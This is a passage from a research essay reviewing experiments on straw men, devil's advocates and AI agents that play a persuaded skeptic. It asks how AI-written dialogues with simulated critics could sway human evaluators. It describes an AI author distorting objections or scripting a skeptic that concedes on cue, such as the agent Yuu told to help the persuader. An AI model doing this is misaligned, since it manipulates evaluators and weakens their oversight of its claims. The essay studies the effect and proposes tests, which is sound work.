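Stevens argues that a straw man can also fool the person whose view it distorts, if that person cannot state their reasons clearly. In one example, Susan leaves her job in the early 1970s because of what people would later call sexual harassment. When she tries to explain this to her father, who depends on her income, he replies that there are annoying people in every job. Susan has no word for what happened to her, so she accepts his description, decides she had no good reason to leave, and begs for her job back. In another example, a man can no longer remember why he favoured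 a private school for his child a year earlier. When his partner says it was snobbery, he comes to believe it. In both cases the distorted version replaces the person's own reasons, so they can no longer use those reasons to correct it.

A sympathetic listener can cause the same harm. In a variation on the story, Susan confides in a friend who has never been harassed but tries hard to see her side. The friend describes the problem as an awkward social situation, and Susan accepts this more readily because she trusts her friend.

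An evaluator reading a simulated critic could be in Susan's position, though Stevens does not discuss AI systems. For example, a councillor might half remember that something is unusual about the town's electricity contract. In the dialogue, the skeptic asks whether the supplier will charge a penalty if the town uses less power, and the defender shows that it won't. The councillor's real worry was the flat yearly fee, but she may take the penalty to be the worry she couldn't put into words, and stop thinking about it.

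### Persuasion when little is at stake

In 2009, the psychologists George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman published one of the first experiments on straw men. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) describes how they asked people to choose between two fictitious candidates for public office based on the candidates' statements. One statement either did or did not include a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

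Across the whole sample, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate when the election was far away and had no effect when the election was in the participant's own state. It also worked better on people who like to settle on an opinion quickly. Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people are not inclined to think carefully about the message.

This fits the theory that the linguist Steve Oswald and the philosopher Marcin Lewiński present in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (2014). They argue that readers use mental shortcuts to work out what an argument means, and that a straw man succeeds when these shortcuts keep readers from recalling the information that would expose it.

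Evaluators of AI output vary widely in how much they have at stake. Councillors who will have to defend the lamps to their own voters have a lot at stake, like the participants who read about a local election. Someone paid to grade AI answers about towns she has never visited has less reason to read closely.

### How much readers notice

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, found that people accept a straw man more readily when it distorts the reason someone gave than when it distorts the conclusion. In their third experiment, people also accepted a straw man more readily when it echoed something the opponent had said explicitly than when it echoed something only implied.

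Readers also found straw men less acceptable when they began with the French word *puisque* (roughly "since") than when the same straw men appeared without it. *Puisque* often signals that a speaker is repeating someone else's reason, so perhaps it prompts readers to check whether the other person really said that. A skilled writer could therefore make a distortion easier to accept by keeping the opponent's conclusion, changing the reason, and leaving out any word that marks the reason as someone else's. A language model could do the same by accident when it paraphrases an objection.

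In these experiments, participants rated how acceptable the reply was. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, tested instead whether readers could tell that one speaker disagreed with the other. French speakers read 40 short dialogues between Barbara and Alexandre. In one, Barbara says society should support young parents better because having a child is expensive. Alexandre replies that the family allowance should go up, and adds either that parents are under economic pressure, which is a fair paraphrase, or that it is only about the money, which is a straw man. One group of 37 rated how much Alexandre agreed with Barbara, and another group of 38 rated how much he disagreed. Schumann converted both sets of ratings to a single six-point scale of agreement.

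Participants thought that Alexandre agreed less with Barbara's reason when he distorted it (4.04) than when he paraphrased it fairly (4.65). The difference was smaller for her proposal (4.42 against 4.65). Schumann concludes that people are not easily fooled. But even the distorted versions scored above the middle of the scale, so readers on average still thought that Alexandre more or less agreed with Barbara, partly because he appeared to endorse her proposal in every version. The study shows that readers are sensitive to a distortion in the sentence right after the original. It doesn't show that they recognised it as a misrepresentation, because nobody asked them whether Alexandre had represented Barbara fairly.

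Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) came closer to this question in *Fallacies and biases*. They recruited 20 people with left-wing views and a strong interest in politics, and showed them 30 pairs of political statements. In 20 pairs, the reply was a straw man. For example, one speaker says that the country should do more to help refugees fleeing war, and the other answers that it can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. Half of the straw men came from the left and half from the right.

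Participants saw each statement for about seven seconds and then answered a yes-or-no question. For the straw man pairs, the question was about what the first speaker had said. Participants made more mistakes when it used the distorted wording than when it used the original wording. Some may have absorbed the distortion, but people who are unsure also tend to answer "yes", which would produce the same pattern. Seremeta and colleagues conclude that the straw men did not alter participants' memory of the original.

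Participants then rated the quality of every statement from 1 to 10, with both statements on the screen and no time limit. The researchers told them to ignore their own opinions. Straw men scored 0.85 points lower than other replies, but left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, a difference about four times as large. On average, a straw man from the participants' own side received 6.01, and a right-wing reply that distorted nothing received 3.12.

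Finally, an interviewer asked participants why they had given each score. Participants mentioned the misrepresentation in fewer than half of the straw men, although they were now reading each pair for the third time. They were no better at spotting it when the straw man came from the political right. Some may have noticed a distortion without mentioning it, since the interviewer never asked about distortion directly. With only 20 participants, all from one side of politics, the exact figures deserve little weight. But the result suggests that people can sense that an argument is poor without being able to say what is wrong with it. An evaluator who does this might lower a score slightly and still approve the answer.

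### The cost to the speaker

If readers dislike straw men, an author who uses them could lose more than he gains. Younis tested this in three experiments with 200 people each, published in the journal *Argumentation*, and preregistered the predictions before collecting the data.

Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation. Typically, the choice was between a charity with low overhead costs and one with higher overheads that did more good per dollar. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them, or did not mention them, before giving an argument for the other charity. Speaker B's own argument was identical in all three versions. In a separate test, 81 people who were asked to rate the accuracy of the restatements on a seven-point scale could tell the two kinds apart, giving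 the accurate ones an average of 4.88 and the misrepresentations 2.54.

Each experiment measured a different outcome, again on seven-point scales. The averages below come from the coefficients that Younis reports.

| Outcome | Accurate restatement | No restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of Speaker B | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Reasonableness of the reply | 4.82 | 4.75 | 4.08 |
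| Persuasiveness | 4.29 | 4.12 | 4.15 |
| Preference for Speaker B's charity | 3.68 | 3.57 | 3.69 |

Misrepresenting Speaker A's arguments clearly made Speaker B seem less trustworthy and the reply less reasonable. Describing them accurately did not reliably improve either impression compared with not mentioning them. In the third experiment, which measured persuasion in two ways, none of the differences was larger than chance would explain, although Younis had predicted that misrepresentation would make the reply less persuasive.

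This is good evidence that a straw man doesn't reliably fool readers. But noticing one may not stop them from being persuaded. Readers thought less of a speaker who misrepresented his opponent, yet they were about as willing to give the money to the charity he recommended. The two results came from different people, so the experiments can't show whether the readers who distrusted him most were also the ones he failed to persuade.

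Younis suggests that participants reasonably separated the speaker's conduct from the strength of his argument. They could do this because the scenario had already described both charities. An evaluator, however, often has to get facts from the same AI system that wrote the skeptic. If she catches it distorting an objection, she has good reason to doubt its other statements, so distrust might reduce persuasion more than it did in this experiment.

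The third experiment also has two limits. First, its data cannot rule out a difference in persuasiveness of about a quarter of a point, in either direction, between misrepresenting Speaker A and not mentioning Speaker A's arguments, which is not much smaller than the 0.35-point loss of trustworthiness. Second, Speaker B never attacked the distorted position. He restated it and moved on to his own argument, whereas in a typical dialogue with a simulated critic, the defender refutes the objection and the critic concedes. If seeing the critic defeated is what persuades readers, the experiment did not test the most important part of such dialogues.

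### Dialogues without an original

Neither Bizer and colleagues nor Younis found that using a straw man had an overall effect on persuasion. Bizer and colleagues found an advantage only among people with little reason to read carefully. Younis asked participants to rate every exchange and excluded those who failed two or more comprehension checks, so differences in attention could explain why a straw man helped in one study and not in the other.

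Schumann, Seremeta and colleagues, and Younis also all showed readers the original position immediately before the distorted one. This condition may matter more for simulated critics, because their readers usually see only the skeptic's version. The council that asked for a dialogue about its lamps would have the residents' letter on file, but most evaluators have no such letter, and many would not know who the real critics are.

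The penalty for misrepresentation seems likely to shrink or disappear in a simulated dialogue, because readers would have no original argument to compare with the author's version. The author might even gain credibility, as writers who answered objections did in O'Keefe's meta-analysis. This is an inference, since none of these experiments withheld the original. Readers might also detect a distortion in other ways. Someone who already holds the objection will recognise a bad version of it, and any reader may suspect that an absurd skeptic was invented.

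The effect on persuasion is harder to predict. Readers who could compare the two versions were no less persuaded by the distorted one, so removing the comparison might not make the distorted version more persuasive. Readers' certainty could change more than persuasion, as it did in the experiments by Rucker and colleagues, but none of the straw man experiments measured certainty or accuracy.

A direct test would need claims with known answers, half of them true, and a real expert's written objection to each. Researchers could write two dialogues per claim, one in which the skeptic states the expert's objection faithfully and one in which the skeptic distorts it. In both, the defender would answer as well as the facts allow. Half of the readers would see the expert's own words before reading the dialogue. All readers would then judge whether the claim is true, state their confidence and rate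 the author's trustworthiness.

If the inference is right, distortion will reduce trust in the author mainly among readers who saw the original. It should also lead people to accept more false claims, especially if they did not see the original. If trust falls equally in both groups, readers have some other way of recognising a straw man, and simulated critics are less of a worry. A separate group should be asked whether the skeptic was fair to the expert. Younis left such a question out of the main experiments because it might change how people read.

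AI developers could also have the skeptic name a real critic and link to what that person wrote, so that readers could catch straw men and hollow men. Even so, Seremeta and colleagues' participants often failed to mention a distortion when they had both statements in front of them. A link would do little to expose a weak man, because the critic's words are already accurate and an evaluator would need to know the critic's other arguments.

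## Assigned devil's advocates compared with real dissenters

Naming a real critic in a dialogue could let readers check quotations, and it may also make them think harder about an objection because they believe that somebody holds it. Psychologists have tested this second effect in groups by comparing real dissenters with *devil's advocates*, people who argue against a proposal because someone has asked them to. A devil's advocate falls between a simulated critic and an independent one, because she is a separate person who usually chooses her own objections but may not care whether she wins.

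The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

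### The same objections from different people

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she and her colleagues tested them in two experiments, both published in 2001. In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000, as Nemeth had expected from earlier tests of the case.

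Each participant then read arguments that seemed to come from the other three, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, also agreed in one condition. In another, B argued for high compensation as B's own opinion. In the last, B made identical arguments because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

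Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. People who had faced a real dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, a response psychologists call *bolstering*.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if the group knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed comments from a script. She appeared either as a real dissenter or as a devil's advocate. When she was a devil's advocate, the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed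 the case she had been asked to argue. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality.

Only the real dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, whatever the group knew about their opinions. The most informative comparison is between the real dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed her own case. In both conditions, the group read the same words from someone it knew to hold that view. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to argue for it, and that request removed the benefit.

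Neither experiment can show whether dissent made people more accurate. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and someone can produce a long, creative list of solutions and still choose a bad one. The researchers also did not measure how certain people were.

### Why an assigned objection might fail

One explanation of these results is that listeners discount an objection that nobody present holds, but still feel they have heard the other side, and so are more comfortable returning to their original view.

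The experiments support the first part but also show that it needs correcting. The devil's advocate who believed her case was still less effective than the real dissenter, so listeners seem to discount even objections that the speaker holds. Nemeth argues that people know an advocate is acting even when her words match her beliefs, and that they can't persuade an actor to change her position. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she similarly says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

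Some of the discounting is reasonable. A real dissenter who has read the same case and reached a different conclusion gives the group a reason to look at it again, whatever her arguments are, while a devil's advocate who privately agrees with the majority does not. But a devil's advocate who is known to disagree also gives the group that reason, so her failure to stimulate the group's thinking is harder to justify.

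The evidence for the second part is weaker. Nemeth infers from the thoughts participants listed that those who faced a devil's advocate were persuading themselves that their first opinion was correct. She compares them with people who faced real dissent, but people who face no dissent may bolster their views just as much as those who face a devil's advocate. In that case, the devil's advocate was useless but not harmful. A direct test would have asked participants whether they felt that the group had considered the other side.

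### Where devil's advocates have helped

Management researchers have judged the technique more favorably. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk say that groups performed better with either devil's advocacy or *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic must also propose an alternative, than when they relied on expert advice that nobody was assigned to challenge. In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger and two colleagues found that both techniques led to better recommendations than discussion aimed at consensus, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily.

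These findings are compatible with Nemeth's. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with real dissenters, while most of the management studies compared them with having no critic at all. A group whose members all agree might benefit from appointing a devil's advocate, but might benefit more from finding someone who really disagrees.

The critics also had different tasks. Nemeth's devil's advocates could only repeat a script, so they could not find a fault that the script left out. In the usual management procedure, some members of a group draft a plan, others criticise its assumptions, and the drafters revise it until both sides can accept it. A critic who spends an hour on the lamp proposal in this way may well ask how the town pays for electricity. The plan then improves even if nobody's thoughts become more balanced, and these management researchers measured the quality of the plan. Practice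 may help too. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed middle managers who used the techniques over time.

Outside the laboratory, a devil's advocate may not put in that effort. According to Business Standard's *Book Extract* on contrarian teams, she has little to gain from a zealous attack and often fails to make one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews evidence that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe and can end up making superficial objections. A devil's advocate may therefore find fewer faults than a real dissenter, and her listeners may also pay less attention to those she finds. Nemeth and her colleagues gave everyone the same arguments, so their results concern only how listeners respond.

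An AI system has no colleagues to offend and can keep producing objections as long as people want them. This might solve the problem of effort, but listeners could still discount its objections.

### AI devil's advocates and accuracy

The most thorough test so far is *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from a separate AI model, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. For most kinds of defendant in the test, 62.5% of the model's predictions were correct, but for Black defendants with few previous crimes, only 37.5% were.

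Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all powered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The devil's advocate challenged either the AI model's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either raised three short objections at the start or took part throughout, replying to what people wrote.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that challenged the AI model's prediction and replied to people made groups significantly more accurate. It improved accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six percentage points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about twice that. The result is fragile because the researchers compared all four versions with the same control group. If none of them worked, there would still be about a one in six chance that at least one would appear to. The gain also came mainly from familiar kinds of case. The devil's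 advocate did not reliably stop groups from following wrong predictions about the defendants for whom the model was least accurate, where groups most needed a critic.

People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, and thought less of the information their teammates provided. Confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions, as in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. A company that chose between these devil's advocates by asking users to rate their own performance would probably reject the one whose groups were most accurate.

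Results for individuals are less encouraging. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, saw the AI system's help and then chose again. For some, the system recommended an answer. For others, it acted as an "analyzer" and showed the evidence for and against each category. For the rest, it acted as a devil's advocate and showed only evidence against the participant's first choice, even when it predicted the same category.

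The devil's advocate reduced overreliance, but it also made people reject more correct advice. When the system was 90% accurate, people did better with a recommendation than with a devil's advocate. When it was 65% accurate, they did better with the analyzer. Part of the explanation is that the devil's advocate objected to every answer, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. Participants were right about 80% of the time on their own, so a typical person would start with 16 correct answers out of 20. Because the devil's advocate objected to all 20, only the highlighted words could help that person work out which four to change.

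*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested AI systems that facilitated a discussion instead of opposing anyone. Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups reached the correct decision. With each of the two versions of facilitation, 26 of 46 did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with devil's advocates, but the result suggests that an AI system can make a group more accurate without acting as an opponent.

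### Whether people treat the objections as real

Chiang and colleagues read the groups' chat logs and found that people generally answered the devil's advocate and sometimes said it had a good point. They lost patience when it repeated itself or asked about facts nobody had, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own".

In other experiments, AI objections improved how group members felt more than they changed what the group decided. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and the junior's bonus depended on the seniors. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. When an AI system added a counterargument after every eight messages, average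 satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and it rose for both seniors and juniors.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger report, covering 96 people. These probably include the original 48, since some averages and interview quotes match, so the two reports should not count as separate confirmations. The final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and the counterarguments did little to change those decisions.

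If people are happier with a decision that the objections barely changed, it may be because they feel the other side has been heard. This is the best evidence so far for the second part of the explanation of Nemeth's results, but it is weak. Being satisfied with a decision is different from being certain about it, and people could reasonably be more satisfied with a choice after considering alternatives and finding them worse. The closest anyone came to measuring the feeling directly was having juniors rate how far the group had considered diverse opinions. Those ratings rose by about one point, but the increase could be due to chance.

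Nemeth's participants took a script seriously because they thought a person meant it. The 2026 experiment also included a condition that reversed this. The junior could privately send real objections to the AI system, which rephrased them and posted them as its own without the seniors knowing. Many juniors said that the group dismissed or overlooked these messages, and they felt less safe speaking up than they did with no AI system. Some seniors apparently ignored the objections because they thought a machine had raised them. One told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

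Other people seem to give way to AI objections easily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five in two versions of the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma. Each participant then read aloud a counterargument to the answer they had given, which the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT. Afterward, 32% reversed their judgment in one version and 37% in the other. No group answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. Neither answer is objectively correct, so the reversals were not necessarily mistakes.

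Participants learned only afterwards that ChatGPT would have opposed either answer, so they could easily have taken the counterargument for the system's considered view. Lee's seniors knew that an AI system was posting objections to their discussion every few minutes. This difference could explain why ChatGPT's counterarguments changed so many judgments and the objections to Lee's seniors changed so few, although the tasks and the social pressures were also very different.

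### From meetings to written dialogues

Nemeth's experiments resemble written dialogues in that the objections participants read came from a script, and nothing they typed could change it. But participants thought they were in a live discussion, and the benefit of real dissent depended on their belief that the dissenter was real. If this carries over to written dialogues, readers may think less about the skeptic's objections when they know that one model wrote both voices than when they mistake the skeptic for a real opponent. Labelling a dialogue as simulated would then prevent readers from treating the skeptic's defeat as evidence, but it might also make them think less about the objections.

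The comparison fails in other ways too. Nemeth's participants, like Tormala and Petty's, were defending an opinion they already held, which readers of a dialogue may not be doing. The skeptic in a dialogue also usually has to concede, while a devil's advocate in a meeting does not.

People in a real meeting can also answer back. If the defender of the lamps gives a poor reply, a councillor can say so, repeat the objection or raise another one. In a script, the author decides when an objection has been answered. Chiang and colleagues found only weak support for the plausible idea that being able to answer back matters a great deal. Groups with an interactive devil's advocate were not reliably more accurate than groups whose devil's advocate spoke only at the start, though they may have been slightly less likely to follow wrong predictions. Even in the latter groups, members could discuss the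 objections with each other, which someone reading a dialogue alone cannot do.

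## AI agents that play a persuaded skeptic

When the skeptic in a fictive dialogue gives in, the audience may be persuaded too. Several researchers in Japan have studied this kind of influence by having one AI agent try to persuade another in front of a human participant. Most of them wanted to make AI systems better at selling goods or encouraging good habits, so they measured persuasion.

### Overheard persuasion

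These experiments build on an older finding about people. *“Overheard” Persuasive Communication Using Agents* (Saito, 2015) reports that the psychologists Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger found in 1962 that a message changed people's opinions more when they overheard it than when the speaker addressed them directly, especially on topics that concerned them personally. The usual explanation is that a speaker who doesn't know you are listening can't be trying to influence you. That explanation shouldn't apply to two animated characters on a website, because visitors know that somebody put the characters there for them to watch.

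Suzuki and Yamada (2004), in *Persuasion through overheard communication by life-like agents*, tested overheard persuasion on a shopping site. In one version, an agent recommended products to the shopper. In the other, the shopper watched it recommend them to a second agent. Shoppers were more inclined to buy after the overheard version, although it had little effect on their impression of the recommending agent. Saito notes that in the pair's 2005 experiment, the second agent only murmured agreement and raised no doubts for the persuader to answer, so a listener can apparently help a sales pitch just by agreeing with it.

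Saito varied how the listener reacted. Forty-five students watched a persuader agent argue for wearing seat belts in the back seat and against late-night snacks and cycling with an umbrella, among other topics. Five times per topic, the student pressed a button to agree or disagree with the persuader, and then the listener reacted. For some students the listener always agreed with the persuader, for others it always disagreed, and for the rest it copied the student's choice. The listener ended every conversation with a positive remark, even after disagreeing five times.

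Students' opinions moved towards the persuader's in all three groups. They moved further with the copying listener than with the one that disagreed, but the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance. Students also found the persuader more trustworthy when the listener copied them, even though the persuader behaved identically in every group. Some students whose listener always agreed said that both agents seemed to be trying to persuade them. A skeptic who voices the reader's own doubts may therefore make the explainer seem more credible. An AI system that has talked with its user for months could probably guess which doubts to include.

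*Effective Engagement by Agents for Sense of Ownership and Self-Determination* (2026) reports an online survey experiment from Keio University with 400 participants. The researchers wanted to know whether people felt that an issue was their own and that they were acting by choice. An agent either addressed the participant or talked to another agent, and its message was directed at either a group or an individual. Messages directed at an individual worked best when participants overheard them. If overhearing a scripted conversation strengthens these feelings, people may underestimate how much the script influenced them.

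### A skeptic who concedes on cue

For *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant had a five-turn text chat with an AI persuader about eating regular meals, balanced meals or both. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the persuader's messages. For three quarters of the participants, it also wrote messages for a second agent, Yuu, which appeared on the participant's side of the screen. In those chats, the persuader wrote first in each turn, followed by Yuu and then the participant.

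Each of the four conditions had 120 people. In two of them, Yuu raised doubts for two turns and began to agree at turn three. Only one of these two groups had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu beforehand, about exercise, sleep or cleaning. A third group also had the friendly chat, but Yuu never conceded. The last group talked to the persuader without Yuu.

Yuu, a simulated critic, could not win the argument. While it was objecting, its instructions were to deepen the discussion, "thereby helping the Persuader Agent to persuade more effectively". It conceded because the software had switched its instructions.

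Sasaki and Inaba measured attitude change on a five-point scale. Beforehand, they asked participants how often they ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance. Afterwards, they asked how often participants *would like* to eat three meals or whether they *would like* to consider balance. Someone who already wanted to eat better could therefore show a change in score without a change in attitude. This inflates the scores in every group, but comparisons between groups are still useful. Participants also rated how persuasive the persuader was overall.

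In the table, each group's attitude change is relative to the group with no second agent, and persuasiveness ratings are relative to the group whose second agent never conceded. Two of the attitude figures, +0.27 and −0.16, come from subtracting differences that Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Second agent | Attitude change, compared with no second agent | Persuasiveness, compared with an agent that never conceded |
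|---|---|---|
| Conceded, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| None | 0 | No reliable difference |
| Conceded, without a chat | −0.16 | +0.40 |
| Never conceded, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | 0 |

The persuader clearly changed people's attitudes more when Yuu conceded than when Yuu held out, by 0.63 points among people who had the friendly chat. But a Yuu who conceded made no reliable difference compared with having no Yuu at all, and among people who didn't have the chat, average attitude change was slightly lower with the concession. Only the group whose Yuu never conceded differed reliably from the people with no second agent, and their attitudes changed less.

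This result resembles the research on two-sided messages, in which unanswered objections made a message less persuasive and answered ones made it slightly more so. But in this study the persuader responded to Yuu's objections in every condition, and the conditions differed in whether Yuu accepted the responses. An author who wants readers to agree therefore has a reason not to write a skeptic who stays unconvinced, even when a fair-minded skeptic would.

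At each turn, participants also rated how far they accepted the persuader's case. When Yuu conceded at turn three, participants' acceptance rose sharply in the same turn. It rose more gradually among people who talked only to the persuader, and most slowly when Yuu held out. During the first two turns, people whose Yuu later conceded were noticeably less accepting than people who talked only to the persuader, so part of the jump was a recovery from doubts Yuu had raised.

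The procedure may also have contributed to the jump. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, while rereading it message by message and judging whether Yuu had accepted the persuasion. They had practised this judgment before the chat, and they answered the final questions about their eating habits after the rereading. Few readers of an ordinary dialogue would pay so much attention to the moment when the skeptic gives in.

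### Following a peer or hearing an answer

Sasaki and Inaba attribute their results to conformity, the tendency to go along with others. Participants may have wanted to fit in with Yuu, or may have taken Yuu's change of mind as a sign that the advice was good. But they also heard the persuader answer objections, and may have changed their minds because the answers were good. The difference matters to an evaluator because only the answers give her a reason to believe the claim.

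The design can only partly separate these explanations. The agents followed the same instructions until Yuu's reply in turn three, whether or not Yuu was about to concede. Participants who had the friendly chat had therefore seen similar objections and answers up to that point, yet only those who then saw Yuu concede reported a jump, so Yuu's reply evidently had an effect of its own. But when Yuu did not concede, it raised another objection. The jump may have appeared in only one group because its members followed Yuu's example, or because the others had just received a new reason for doubt.

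Both processes seem plausible from the published transcripts. In one transcript, Yuu never conceded and kept mentioning obstacles, such as extra washing-up. The participant, whose child refused to eat vegetables, agreed about the washing-up and added more difficulties. In another, Yuu conceded at turn three, but the participant still objected that cheese and tomatoes had become expensive. The persuader then suggested cheaper foods, such as eggs, and pointed out that poor health costs money too. The participant's acceptance rose only after that, from one to five on the five-point scale.

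The friendly chat contained no arguments about food, yet it added 0.43 points of attitude change when Yuu conceded. This seems to be better evidence for conformity, but the chat may have helped the persuader tailor its arguments as well as making Yuu more likeable. The persuader apparently had access to the chat. In one transcript, it opens its case by comparing healthy eating to an interest in languages and to playing music while cleaning, which had presumably come up earlier.

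Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, came closer to isolating conformity. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. In each case, people heard the same arguments, divided among the agents. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked to three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved slightly away from it. People also felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one.

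The extra agents added no information, so this is fairly good evidence that people can conform to AI agents. The effect is not dependable, since it appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars, and five agents did not shift opinions more than three did. Still, a doubtful reader of a dialogue is in a similar position when the skeptic concedes, because she loses an ally and faces two speakers who agree.

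Experimenters could separate the explanations by varying only the skeptic's last line in each written dialogue. The skeptic would concede, remain unconvinced or say nothing more. In half of the dialogues, the defender's final answer would miss the point of the objection. If readers still sided with the defender when the skeptic conceded, they would be responding to the concession rather than the answer.

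### Changing the form and keeping the facts

A skeptic who concedes may add little, because the form of a persuasive conversation often matters less than its content. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were a hoax. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI system then tried to talk them out of it, over three rounds of conversation in the standard version. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the theory was true.

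The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2, so the figures in the table are best compared within each experiment.

| Experiment | Version | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Framed as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
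| 1 | AI informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | AI avoids evidence and reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

The researchers framed the exchange as a debate by telling participants that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other, but they didn't change the AI's instructions. Belief fell about as far as it did in the standard dialogue. Replacing the dialogue with a single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, so the back-and-forth may have helped a little. The only change that made a large difference was removing evidence and reasoning, which cut the effect by about two thirds.

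The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The debate framing could have made the conversation anywhere from a third less persuasive to nearly one and a half times as persuasive. The results show that the effect does not require a friendly framing or a long exchange, but they do not show that the conversation's form makes no difference.

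They also concern a different kind of dialogue, in which the participant was the skeptic rather than someone watching a scripted third party object and concede. Even the single message responded to reasons the participant had given, whereas a scripted skeptic may never raise the reader's own doubts.

Costello and colleagues analysed the AI's messages and found no detectable relationship between its attempts to build rapport and how far belief fell. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, a friendly chat increased attitude change. The topics may explain the difference, because Costello's participants were judging whether something had happened, while Sasaki and Inaba's were deciding whether to make an effort. Few people doubt that balanced meals are healthy, and Yuu's objections were mostly about time and trouble. When a peer agrees to try a new habit, that is some evidence that the habit is manageable,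 although Yuu is an AI agent and doesn't eat. A peer's agreement is weaker evidence that a factual claim is true, so a conceding skeptic could have less effect on an evaluator who is checking facts.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found that the form of the interaction made little difference. The study, conducted entirely in Hebrew, examined 200 people's opinions on controversial civil policies. Participants adopted the views of language models and humans to a similar extent, and their opinions changed in every mode of interaction tested.

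### Whether people accept more false claims

None of these experiments measured whether a persuaded skeptic, or any other conversational form, leads people to accept more false claims. Suzuki and Yamada measured interest in buying. Saito's agents and Sasaki and Inaba's agents mostly gave sensible advice, so following it was usually not a mistake. The experiments also didn't measure how certain people were of their opinions separately from the opinions themselves.

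The AI in *Just the Facts* always argued against the participant's theory. A web-searching language model rated about 70% of the theories in the first experiment as false or mostly false. In the standard dialogue, belief in those theories fell by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 points in the whole sample, so it fell less for theories that might be partly true. This is mildly reassuring, but the AI never argued *for* a false theory, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study accepted false answers about as readily as true ones.

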